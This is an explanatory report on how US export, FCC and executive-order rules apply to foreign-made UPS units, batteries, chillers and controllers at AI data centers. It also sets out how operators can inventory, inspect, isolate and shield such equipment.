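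Trade seems to explain the delay better than any new view of the risk. In October 2025 the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to a truce in which China promised to delay export limits on rare earths, minerals that much electronics manufacturing needs. Two sources said that Commerce's leaders then told the staff who police foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Reuters that China sees a stable relationship as one with no new technology restrictions, and that its hold on rare earths "ties the president's hands". Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that the US was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting Beijing gain leverage elsewhere, including in data centers.

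The Chinese embassy told Reuters that Beijing opposes "turning trade and technological issues into political weapons". The embassy did not address whether the equipment is safe, and its objection would apply equally to justified and unjustified restrictions.

One of Reuters' sources thought the office's new head, Katelyn Christ, might revive some of the measures if relations worsened after the summit. The FCC and the White House issued the next two restrictions on power equipment. The FCC's covers inverters from every foreign country, and the White House's applies to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Neither restriction mentions China in its operative wording.

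### Two definitions of an inverter in 23 days

The FCC added foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List on July 28, 2026. The listing keeps new models off the market but does not make it illegal to own or run an inverter. Models that already had FCC authorization keep it. A foreign producer can also ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts its device.

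The FCC's list used to consist of companies, beginning in March 2021 with Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made goods, first drones and then routers, inverters and advanced robots. The FCC said the inverter entry does not trigger the restrictions it applies to companies named on the list, because the entry identifies the equipment "by place of production, not by entity".

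The first definition applied to inverters with components that allow remote communication, control or monitoring through "WiFi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connection". The law firm Steptoe read it as broad enough to include UPS units and rectifiers. It was unclear whether an ordinary network cable counted as a "similar connection", which mattered to data centers because most large UPS units communicate over a cable.

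The Department of War answered on August 19, and the FCC published a new definition the next day. Under it, a cable counts, and so does an empty slot for a network card, but the device must now also be utility-interactive, like the inverter at a solar farm. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described the change as a reversal of the broad July restrictions. For a grid battery with only a cable connection, though, the August text is clearer and stricter than the July text.

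An ordinary UPS now falls outside the definition, even in eco-mode, because it sends no power back to the grid. Some operators may want to sell UPS battery power to the grid, and a unit built for that would probably be covered. The definition could therefore cover one UPS model but not a nearly identical one that lacks this optional feature.

The Department of War also exempted inverters that qualify for the Advanced Manufacturing Tax Credit, a subsidy for making energy components in the United States. It reasoned that Congress and the president had already decided to treat such inverters as domestic. An inverter can therefore be exempted because of its tax eligibility, without anyone examining its communications for security risks. The credit does exclude components made with "material assistance from a prohibited foreign entity". The alternative test requires 65 percent American content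 but does not screen the remaining 35 percent for foreign involvement. A maker needs to pass only one of the two tests.

### Are the impacts of a UPS only local?

The Department of War dropped the other inverters because it judged their impacts local and manageable. The Department wrote in its determination, which the FCC published, that devices that cannot connect to the grid "generally do not pose risk to the public utility grid".

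A UPS isn't utility-interactive, but it is connected to the utility grid and draws power from it all day through its rectifier. If the UPS stops or switches to its batteries, the grid loses that load at once. The department treated "non-utility-interactive" and "incapable of connection to the utility grid" as the same thing, which is wrong for a UPS.

Losing one site would probably not matter much to the grid. The grid operator PJM kept running when it lost about 3,800 megawatts of data center load in July 2026, and a one-gigawatt campus is about a quarter of that. But if four such campuses used the same UPS model and installed the same faulty update on the same night, the loss would exceed the largest PJM has ever had. The argument that impacts would be local therefore weakens as more sites share a supplier.

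The second half of the argument, that local staff can manage the problem, is fair if a unit simply switches off. It is less convincing if the fault starts a battery fire like the one in Daejeon, where recovery took 95 days.

The two determinations also use different standards of harm. In July the security agencies cited the risk of a supply disruption that could hurt "sectors critical to national security" and a cyber risk to critical infrastructure. In August the Department of War cited both risks again for utility-interactive inverters, but exempted the rest because they do not threaten "the interconnected power system". That reasoning leaves out the possibility that an inverter serves a building important to national security. A local outage has national effects if it hits a campus that trains a country's most capable AI models or serves them to its government.

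An eight-kilowatt German-made solar inverter for a US home needs a conditional approval if it is a new model with Wi-Fi, while a three-megawatt Chinese UPS that powers thousands of AI chips does not.

The department may have left out UPS units for practical reasons. The FCC's entry applies to every foreign country, so including them would also have kept new European and Japanese models off the market, and hospitals and banks depend on those. A narrower rule covering only UPS units from particular countries, or those that accept commands from abroad, would have avoided this.

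### The order of August 26, 2026

Six days after the FCC narrowed its definition, Trump declared a second emergency over the bulk-power system (*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, Federal Register, 2026). The order mentions data centers and artificial intelligence once, as grid customers that have made the country more dependent on electricity than it was in 2020.

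The correct number for the order is 14421, as printed in the Federal Register. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* prints it as Executive Order 14420, and some law firms copied that number. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) explains that the order was "previously numbered" 14420. A search for commentary needs to include both numbers.

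The order does not bar anything by itself, although news reports called it a ban. It covers deals for "foreign-produced" equipment that involve some foreign interest and were initiated after August 26. These purchases are legal until the Secretary of Energy determines two things. The first is that a person under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, made or supplied the equipment or something attached to it. The second is that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, a risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

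A Covered Foreign Entity is a country under a US arms embargo, anyone under such a country's control or jurisdiction, or anyone else the secretary designates. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, counts 24 countries, of which China matters most. In Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), the grid security consultant Patrick Miller cautions that buyers have no list to work from until the Energy Department publishes one.

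The order's test of Chinese involvement fits the actual risk better than the FCC's because it also covers the "software, firmware, digital service, maintenance service, or remote-access capability" that comes with the equipment. The secretary could therefore find that the order covers a South Korean battery because it comes with a Chinese monitoring service.

The ban on new purchases applies to "foreign-produced" equipment, meaning equipment "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". If a company assembled the same battery in Kentucky, with the same Chinese monitoring service, the ban would arguably not apply. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists domestically assembled equipment among the open questions.

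#### Equipment already in place

Most purchasing rules don't cover equipment that is already installed, but this order also lets the department set conditions on foreign-made or foreign-operated equipment that owners installed before August 26, once the secretary has made the same kind of findings. The department can tell owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect, replace or remove it. Before ordering isolation or removal, the secretary has to consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements exist, and may allow the work to be phased. Large transformers take years to arrive, so a removal order without a long phase-in could do more damage than the equipment would.

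The department does not seem to know what equipment is installed. In September it asked owners which records they keep, such as country of manufacture, firmware version and remote-access routes, and which of these are usually missing. According to Ampyx Cyber, the department also asked how to estimate a machine's origin when records are incomplete, and which measures short of removal work best.

For projects under construction, the order may cover equipment bought before the cutoff but installed after it, because it counts "installation" as a transaction in its own right. If a developer signed for a Chinese transformer in July 2026 and installs it in 2028, the developer could argue that the deal began before the cutoff, and the government could argue that the installation began after it. The order also applies "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before its date, which supports the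 government's argument.

#### Transformers, UPS units and the edge of the grid

The order covers transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more and leaves out "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy". The big transformer in a large AI site's own substation takes in power above 69,000 volts and sends it out well below that. It is the data center equipment the order most clearly covers, and developers have been buying such units from China. The smaller transformers and switchgear it feeds look more like local distribution.

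It is less clear whether the order covers UPS units. The order defines its subject as "items used in bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations", then gives a long list that includes "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure". On a narrow reading, it covers a UPS only inside a substation, control room or power plant, which leaves out data halls. On a broad reading, the drafters must have had other buildings in mind, because a UPS in a grid control room always supports critical infrastructure and the phrase would otherwise add nothing. The order doesn't define critical infrastructure. It also excludes items with "broader application beyond the bulk-power system" that have nothing to do with its security concerns, which helps a UPS maker that sells mainly to offices.

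The narrow reading seems more natural, because the opening words govern the whole list. But the drafting is too loose to be very confident. The definition of the bulk-power system begins "a system that: (i) facilities and control systems", which is missing a verb, and another clause places the prohibitions in section 1 when they are in section 2. Stoel Rives also lists the treatment of UPS units and storage connected at distribution voltage as unresolved.

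#### The rules due by December 24

The Energy Department has 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules. It asked for public comments on September 9 and took them until October 9. In *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), the department promised "a predictable path forward" for both existing equipment and future purchases. It does not appear to have published the rules as of December 5. Bonner, citing the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, writes that they could include a list of approved vendors and equipment, a licensing system, or orders that owners isolate or remove equipment they already have.

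By about February 22, 2027, the department must also recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would favor American-made energy equipment. The changes would apply to federal agencies, including any that build their own AI data centers, but not to a private company's data center campus.

### Cameras and the meaning of critical infrastructure

The Covered List entries for Hikvision and Dahua date from March 2021 and have a condition that the Huawei and ZTE entries lack. They cover the companies' video equipment only "to the extent it is used for" public safety, the security of government buildings, "physical security surveillance of critical infrastructure" and other national security purposes. A camera at an AI data center would meet this condition if the building counts as critical infrastructure, but the list does not define that term.

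The condition on use is hard to apply because the FCC authorizes a camera model before anyone buys it, while the use depends on where a customer installs it. The same model could be covered in one building but not in another.

A Hikvision camera sold under another label is still covered, because the entries apply to equipment "produced or provided by" the named companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates. The buyer may not know that Hikvision made it, however, and the FCC warns that its published list of affiliates is not comprehensive.

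This barrier does not apply to a Chinese camera maker that is neither on the list nor an affiliate of a listed maker. The list also does not require private owners to remove cameras they have already installed.

### Five machines at one site

Suppose a private company is building a 500-megawatt AI campus in the United States, fed by a 230,000-volt line. In November 2026 it orders five machines, all assembled in China, each a new model with a network link to its maker.

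| Equipment | FCC Covered List | August 2026 order, if the secretary makes the required findings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid battery | Covers the inverter, not the cells or the battery-management system | Covers it if it connects at 69,000 volts or more; unclear below that |
| UPS | Does not cover it since August 20 | Unclear |
| Hikvision camera | Covers it if the campus is critical infrastructure | Does not cover it |
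| Chiller | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Building controller | Does not cover it | Probably does not cover it |

The grid battery faces the most rules. Its inverter works in both directions and feeds the grid, so it meets the FCC's August definition, and a new Chinese model cannot get authorization without a conditional approval. If the company paired Chinese cells with an American inverter, the battery-management system would still be Chinese, and its link to the maker could stay open. Whether the August order then applies could depend on wiring. If the battery feeds the 230,000-volt side of the substation, it is a storage system on the bulk-power system. If it sits on the site's own 34,500-volt network, the exclusion for local distribution may exempt it, even though the battery, its software and its maker are the same.

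The UPS passes the FCC's test because it does not export power. A Huawei UPS would probably pass too. Huawei is on the Covered List, but its entry covers "telecommunications equipment" and a UPS is power equipment. A lawyer could argue that the UPS's network card is a communications product. Whether the August order covers the UPS depends on how the Energy Department defines "supporting critical infrastructure."

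A chiller's motor drives contain small inverters, and under the July definition a drive with its own wireless link could have counted as a power inverter. The August definition excludes such drives because they supply a motor rather than the grid. The executive order covers only the items on its list, which does not include chillers or other cooling equipment.

The building controller comes closest to being covered, because the order lists "industrial control systems" along with programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The order would cover a controller in a power plant but not the same controller running a data center's pumps, which is not in a substation, control room or generating station and has uses far beyond the grid. The controller also fits none of the categories on the Covered List.

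How heavily the rules cover a piece of equipment has little to do with whether it could stop the computers. Without the grid battery, the site would lose some flexibility, but the chips would normally keep running on grid power. A false command from the building controller could stop the chillers, and a liquid-cooled hall might then overheat within minutes. Fewer rules cover the controller because agencies wrote them to protect the grid from its own equipment, and a pump inside a building poses no threat to the grid.

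The shelved Commerce plan was based on where equipment would be installed, not on its effect on the grid, so it might have covered all five machines. If Commerce meant only computers and network gear, it might have covered none.

### What industry objects to

Grid companies' main complaint about the August order is that it classifies equipment by country. Industry sources told Bonner anonymously that regulation should be based on technical risk, not origin. In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, Trabish (2026) reports support for the order's purpose, but also criticism that restrictions based on "geography, rather than function and capability" would threaten investment.

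Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that equipment makers want clearer rules for software and digital products, whose country of origin can be hard to determine. A controller's firmware may combine an American operating system, a library from a European company and code that engineers in China wrote for a German employer. The order covers software that a person under a Covered Foreign Entity's jurisdiction "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied", but doesn't specify how much of the code must come from such a person.

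A source involved in the public comments told Bonner that the order "doesn't really provide a lot of exact details", and that companies cannot tell how far back into existing projects it might go. Many comments asked the department to keep using NERC's cybersecurity standards instead of writing new ones. That would suit utilities, which already work under those standards, but it would do little for AI sites because NERC is still writing its first standards for large computing loads.

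These companies buy or sell the equipment, so they have an interest in a looser rule, but their argument has merit. The attacks in Poland and France and on American water utilities exploited weak passwords, open connections and known flaws, mostly in Western products. A rule about how equipment works could require machines to block outside commands the owner hasn't approved, or require a UPS to accept only firmware with a valid signature. It would apply to all five machines on the example campus, and also to the American building software and French UPS units that a rule based on country does not cover.

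A rule based only on function would miss harmful updates sent by the maker, because they would carry a valid signature. To cover them, a rule has to be based on who controls the update server as well. The August order does this in its clause on firmware, services and remote access, but only for equipment on the grid.

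## What can an operator do about it?

The rules leave out most facility equipment, so the company that owns or runs the site has to decide what to do about it. The first step is a complete list of the equipment, which costs little and which every other measure depends on. Cutting the equipment's outside connections costs more but removes most ways to attack it remotely. Replacement comes last because it costs the most and suppliers are scarce.

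### Listing the equipment

WilmerHale advises developers to trace where each system comes from and who ultimately owns or controls each vendor while they are still planning the site. They should also identify which systems could communicate with the outside, through which channels and with whom. Buyers have the most leverage before signing, so this is a good time to demand a list of hardware parts, the right to open a sample, and a machine that works without the maker's cloud service. A buyer who doesn't ask may end up with a contract that forbids inspection, like those Idaho National Laboratory described.

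For a UPS, a useful record would include:

- the model, the serial number and the firmware version of each processor
- every communication part, including empty slots for network cards
- every person or company with a login
- the end date of the service contract

The firmware version matters most when somebody publishes a flaw. An owner with a list of its equipment and firmware versions could have found its vulnerable Smart-UPS units within minutes of the Armis disclosure.

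The record should also name the maker of any cellular module. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, module makers keep remote access to their products to send software and firmware updates. If a European company's chiller contains one of these modules, both that company and the module's maker could therefore have remote access to the chiller.

Such a list goes out of date. US officials told GAO that even a good list of a company's subsidiaries would be accurate only on the day it was compiled, because companies change names and buy and sell one another. Repairs and updates change the equipment too. An opinion article in CyberScoop recommends tracing parts from chip manufacture through installation and keeping plans ready to switch vendors quickly if sanctions rule one out.

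### Inspecting the equipment

A list records only what suppliers disclose, so an owner has to examine the machines to find anything the suppliers left out. Engineers have four main ways to do this.

In a teardown, testers open a unit, photograph the circuit boards and look up each chip by its part number. In a radio sweep, they use a receiver to measure signal strength at each frequency. To capture traffic, they set a network switch to send a copy of everything a device transmits to a computer that records it. For firmware analysis, they read the software out of the device's memory and study what it can do.

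| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Radios, antennas and chips missing from the parts list | Functions inside a normal chip; parts in units nobody opened |
| Radio sweep | Radios that transmit during the sweep | Radios that are switched off or only receive |
| Traffic capture | Unexpected destinations, volumes or times | The content of encrypted messages; traffic over a hidden radio |
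| Firmware analysis | Built-in passwords, remote commands, known flaws | A hidden trigger for a normal function; anything a later update adds |

Teardowns are expensive, so owners usually open only a sample. If an attacker has altered *k* of *N* units and engineers open *n* at random, the chance of missing every altered unit is C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* units from *a*. Suppose a site has 100 UPS units and five are altered. Opening 10 would miss all five 58 percent of the time, and the owner would have to open 45 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the maker altered every unit, opening one is enough. Comparing the firmware of all 100 units is cheaper, but engineers have to read it directly from memory, because a tampered device could report a false version number.

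A radio sweep can detect a modem only while it is transmitting. A modem that connects for one minute a week has less than a 1 percent chance of transmitting during a one-hour sweep. Engineers can improve the odds of detection by putting the machine in a shielded room with a test transmitter that imitates a cell tower, since an active modem will try to register with it.

A dormant function in the maker's own firmware is the hardest thing to find. Technicians need a command that switches off a UPS's output for maintenance, so finding that command doesn't show that anything is wrong. The command becomes dangerous if the firmware also contains a hidden trigger for it, such as a date or a secret message. Trial and error will not reveal a well-chosen message. Trying every 64-bit number at a million per second, for example, would take about 585,000 years. An analyst who reads the code may spot the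 check for the trigger, but a careful programmer could make it look like an ordinary bug.

An owner who relies on firmware analysis also has to repeat it after every update, because the earlier results no longer apply.

### The Norwegian bus test

One of the few inspections that an owner has described publicly involved buses. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a 2025 test by Ruter, the company that runs public transport in Oslo and neighboring Akershus. Ruter compared a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong with a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL to find out whether the buses' cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could control a bus remotely.

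Ruter took the buses into a mine in Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals, so a receiver there would pick up only what the bus transmitted. Specialists from the telephone company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway helped, according to Bus-News. Engineers also took the buses apart, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*.

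The cameras on both buses had no internet connection. But the Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card, and its mobile connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong used the link for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no such link, and a technician has to plug in to update it, as ScandAsia explains. The experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. Someone other than Yutong might have been able to exploit them, but the platform's provider has since fixed them.

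Some press reports overstated the result. MCAC's *Chinese-made buses in Norway can be halted remotely, spurring increased security* states that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter found a path to the power controls but did not report that anyone had used it to stop a bus. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Yutong called remote intervention technically impossible. Yutong's claim is hard to reconcile with the connection Ruter found, unless the bus rejects commands that Ruter did not try.

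Ruter could respond quickly because the bus had a single connection to the outside, which staff can cut by removing the SIM card. Ruter also began work on a firewall and on a way to delay updates so that its staff can examine them before they reach the bus. It promised stricter requirements for future purchases. It expects later buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected. Data centers that let one building-management system run everything are harder to isolate for the same reason.

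A Danish review used a much weaker method, relying on questionnaires and documents without testing any buses. The transit company Movia, which hired the consultancy EY to do the review, said in September 2026 that it gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong's paperwork met every requirement on software updates. But a questionnaire can't reveal a part or function that the supplier doesn't disclose, and finding those is the main reason to inspect equipment.

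Results from one country may not apply in another. The British government says that Yutong buses in the UK get their updates in workshops, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). That could be true even if Yutong buses elsewhere can be updated remotely, because a maker can sell differently configured versions of the same product. So a data center owner can't rely on someone else's teardown of a similar UPS unless the hardware and firmware match.

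### Cutting the connections

Network isolation works better for building equipment than for a bus, because building equipment stays on site. Operators can put it on its own network, with logins separate from those for the office and the AI servers. The firewall should block outgoing connections as well as incoming ones, except to destinations that staff have approved, because cloud monitoring starts its connections from inside the network.

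A one-way data link, or data diode, gives stronger protection. It is an optical cable with a transmitter on the facility side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but the hardware has no path for a command to return. Most network protocols rely on a reply to each message, so the operator needs a small computer on each side to handle the replies. The diode protects only the connection it sits on, and a modem that a technician forgot to remove would bypass it.

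Once equipment is isolated, its vendor can no longer diagnose a fault remotely, so the owner has to send the vendor the readings or pay for a visit. In the Danish review, EY noted that remote service makes maintenance easier but makes operators more dependent on their suppliers. An owner can still allow remote help by connecting the link for one session, watching what the engineer does and unplugging it afterwards.

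Visiting technicians should work on a laptop that belongs to the site, with a member of staff beside them. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is for AI sites that want to withstand the most capable state hackers. It has stricter rules for the most sensitive areas, where sites must escort vendors continuously and log everything they do.

Operators should test updates on one unit first. A site with two power feeds could run new firmware on a test unit for a few weeks, install it on one feed, and wait again before updating the other. A faulty or malicious update would then be less likely to stop both feeds at once. Staff can also set the test unit's clock forward, which might set off malicious code designed to run on a certain date. Delaying updates leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, but that matters less on an isolated network than on a controller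 that anyone on the internet can reach.

Staff should also keep offline copies of working firmware and settings, because a backup let the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, restart quickly.

An owner should check that an isolated machine keeps working before relying on it. Deye's inverters apparently kept running without an internet connection, but a maker could design a license check that shuts a machine down when it can't reach a server. Running a unit offline for a month would reveal a monthly check, but not a yearly one.

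### Blocking a hidden radio

An undocumented cellular radio would bypass all these network measures, so the most reliable remedy is to remove it. If it sits in a socket, a technician can pull it out. If it is soldered to the main board, the technician may have to disconnect the antenna or cut power to the chip, which could void the warranty or the safety certification. A radio with its antenna disconnected may still work at close range.

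Where removal isn't practical, the owner can shield the room or cabinet with metal. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for computers that handle the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, over a wide range of frequencies, including most mobile phone bands. A typical cellular modem transmits at about 0.2 watts, so only 20 trillionths of a watt would get through, and the distance to the tower would weaken the signal much further. These racks are meant to stop the computers' own emissions from leaking out, but a shield of the same quality around a battery room would block a hidden modem's signals in both directions.

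Shielding is difficult because power cables, pipes and ventilation have to pass through the metal. Each opening needs a filter or a special fitting, and a door left open defeats the shield. Staff can test the shield by leaving an ordinary phone inside and checking whether it still finds a network.

### Protection that software cannot override

If an attacker gets through anyway, the damage depends on which of the equipment's protections work without software. A thermal cutoff can be as simple as a metal strip that bends when it gets hot. Electricians wire it into the circuit that holds a battery's main switch closed. When the strip bends, the circuit breaks, the switch opens, and no command can close it until the battery cools. A mechanical relay can similarly back up a circuit breaker's digital relay. It senses the current through a coil and trips the breaker even if the digital relay's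 settings are corrupted.

Unlike a battery, which is safest disconnected, a cooling pump is safest running, so a device that stops it on a false temperature reading would cause the outage it should prevent. A better safeguard is a manual switch that connects the motor directly to the power supply, bypassing the building-management system and the motor drive. The pump then runs at full speed, which wastes electricity but keeps the racks cool. Valves on the cooling loop should stay open if their controller fails.

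Bypassing failed UPS units by hand takes trained staff. If each unit takes 15 minutes, one team would need 25 hours to bypass 100 units, and four teams would need just over six. A yearly drill would show whether the switches work and whether the night shift knows the safe order for operating them.

Using a different maker's equipment on each power feed protects a site from losing both feeds to a single bad update. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody misuses a given maker's update channel during the life of the site, and that any two makers' risks are independent. If one maker supplies the equipment for both feeds, the chance of losing both this way is 1 percent. With two makers, it falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance of losing at least one feed rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Using two makers therefore makes sense only if the site can run on one feed.

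The risks from different makers' equipment are rarely fully independent, as the related flaws in APC's UPS units and Aruba's switches showed. Using a second maker also requires more training and a second stock of spare parts. Thiergart and colleagues recommend diverse suppliers only "where feasible", and the shortage of transformers often makes that infeasible.

### Replacing Chinese batteries at Camp Lejeune

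The American utility Duke Energy gave up an almost new battery system that used batteries from the Chinese maker CATL. Duke had installed it on land it leases inside Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. At the opening, the base described the 11-megawatt system as the largest in the state. RenewEconomy's *CATL big battery to be removed from US Marine base* reports that the system started work in March 2023, beside a 13-megawatt solar farm, and could run at full power for an hour.

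Duke disconnected the batteries in December 2023 after lawmakers and experts objected to CATL's links to China's ruling Communist Party (Martina 2023). According to Fox News, it did so almost immediately after more than two dozen lawmakers, led by Senator Marco Rubio, raised the issue. In February 2024, under pressure from Congress, Duke confirmed that it would decommission the batteries and phase out CATL products at its civilian projects too (Martina 2024). Bowman reports that Duke set a 2027 target for the phase-out and promised Camp Lejeune a replacement from "a domestic or allied nation supplier".

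Nobody appears to have published a technical finding against these batteries. Duke told Energy-Storage.news (*CATL battery storage unit disconnected at Marine Corps installation*) that the batteries had no connection to the base's network. They were connected to Duke's system, so an intruder would have been closer to the utility's network than to the Marines'. According to SOFX, CATL called its batteries passive devices that cannot communicate. That is true of battery cells, but a storage system also needs a battery-management system, and CATL advertises remote monitoring for its products. It is not publicly known whether the Camp Lejeune system had a remote monitoring link.

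Duke does not appear to have published the cost of the replacement. It was able to switch the batteries off within days of the lawmakers' complaint but gave itself about three years to remove CATL products elsewhere. A grid battery is easier to switch off than the batteries in a UPS, which protect the computers every day. A data center owner would have to install new UPS batteries first or run for a while with less protection. Unless an inspection has found something serious, it makes more sense to isolate the existing batteries and buy from another supplier when they wear out.

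Avoiding Chinese suppliers can raise costs. The Danish company Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future contracts would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year, according to EconoTimes. It cited higher purchase and operating costs, worse battery warranties and late deliveries. A data center buyer would face different prices, but would also have to consider more than the purchase price.

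### What the published guidance covers

No finished security standard for AI data centers appears to cover how to secure a UPS or a chiller. NIST's guide to operational technology applies to any industry, and its advice on separate networks and remote access suits data centers well. Newer guidance for AI sites deals mainly with the computers.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST published in July, discusses storage, accelerators and the management controllers in servers. It leaves the operational technology that runs power and cooling to a separate initiative, along with the building, the supply chain and staff. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. NIST (2026) also held a workshop on AI data center security with a session on facilities, including operational technology and power. The workshop agenda listed a talk on a planned security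 framework and another on a standard from the research organization RAND.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest, but its ban on wireless devices may not cover battery rooms. The ban and a radio-shielding requirement apply in "Red Zones", the areas that contain computers with access to protected models. An area with no network path to those models is a "Black Zone". If an operator follows the usual advice and puts its batteries on a separate network, the battery room could apparently be a Black Zone, where the ban does not apply. Keeping the models available is also a goal of the draft, and a hidden radio in the battery room could threaten that. The draft also calls for testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to check that they reject unsigned firmware. The same test would be useful for UPS controllers.

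Two think tanks have pointed out the wider gap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts, lists tampering with cooling or power systems before installation as a neglected threat. It calls on governments to map which components come from China and move their production elsewhere. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. It says operational technology matters more when the attacker is a government, but none of its four near-term recommendations is specifically about power or cooling.

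Industry bodies are writing documents about the equipment, mostly for purposes other than security. *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust*, from the telecommunications trade group TIA, comes closest to security advice. TIA wants operators to verify the integrity of hardware, firmware and software before deployment, in building systems as well as computers. ASHRAE, the engineering society behind BACnet, has helped write a voluntary framework for the power and cooling of AI data centers, but it is about energy efficiency.

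A group within TIA is also preparing a standard for companies that supply power and cooling equipment, with certification planned for 2027, according to BriefGlance's *New DCE 9000 Standard to Fortify AI-Driven Data Center Infrastructure*. The standard concerns quality, and a company that makes reliable chillers can still keep a poorly protected login to every one it sells.
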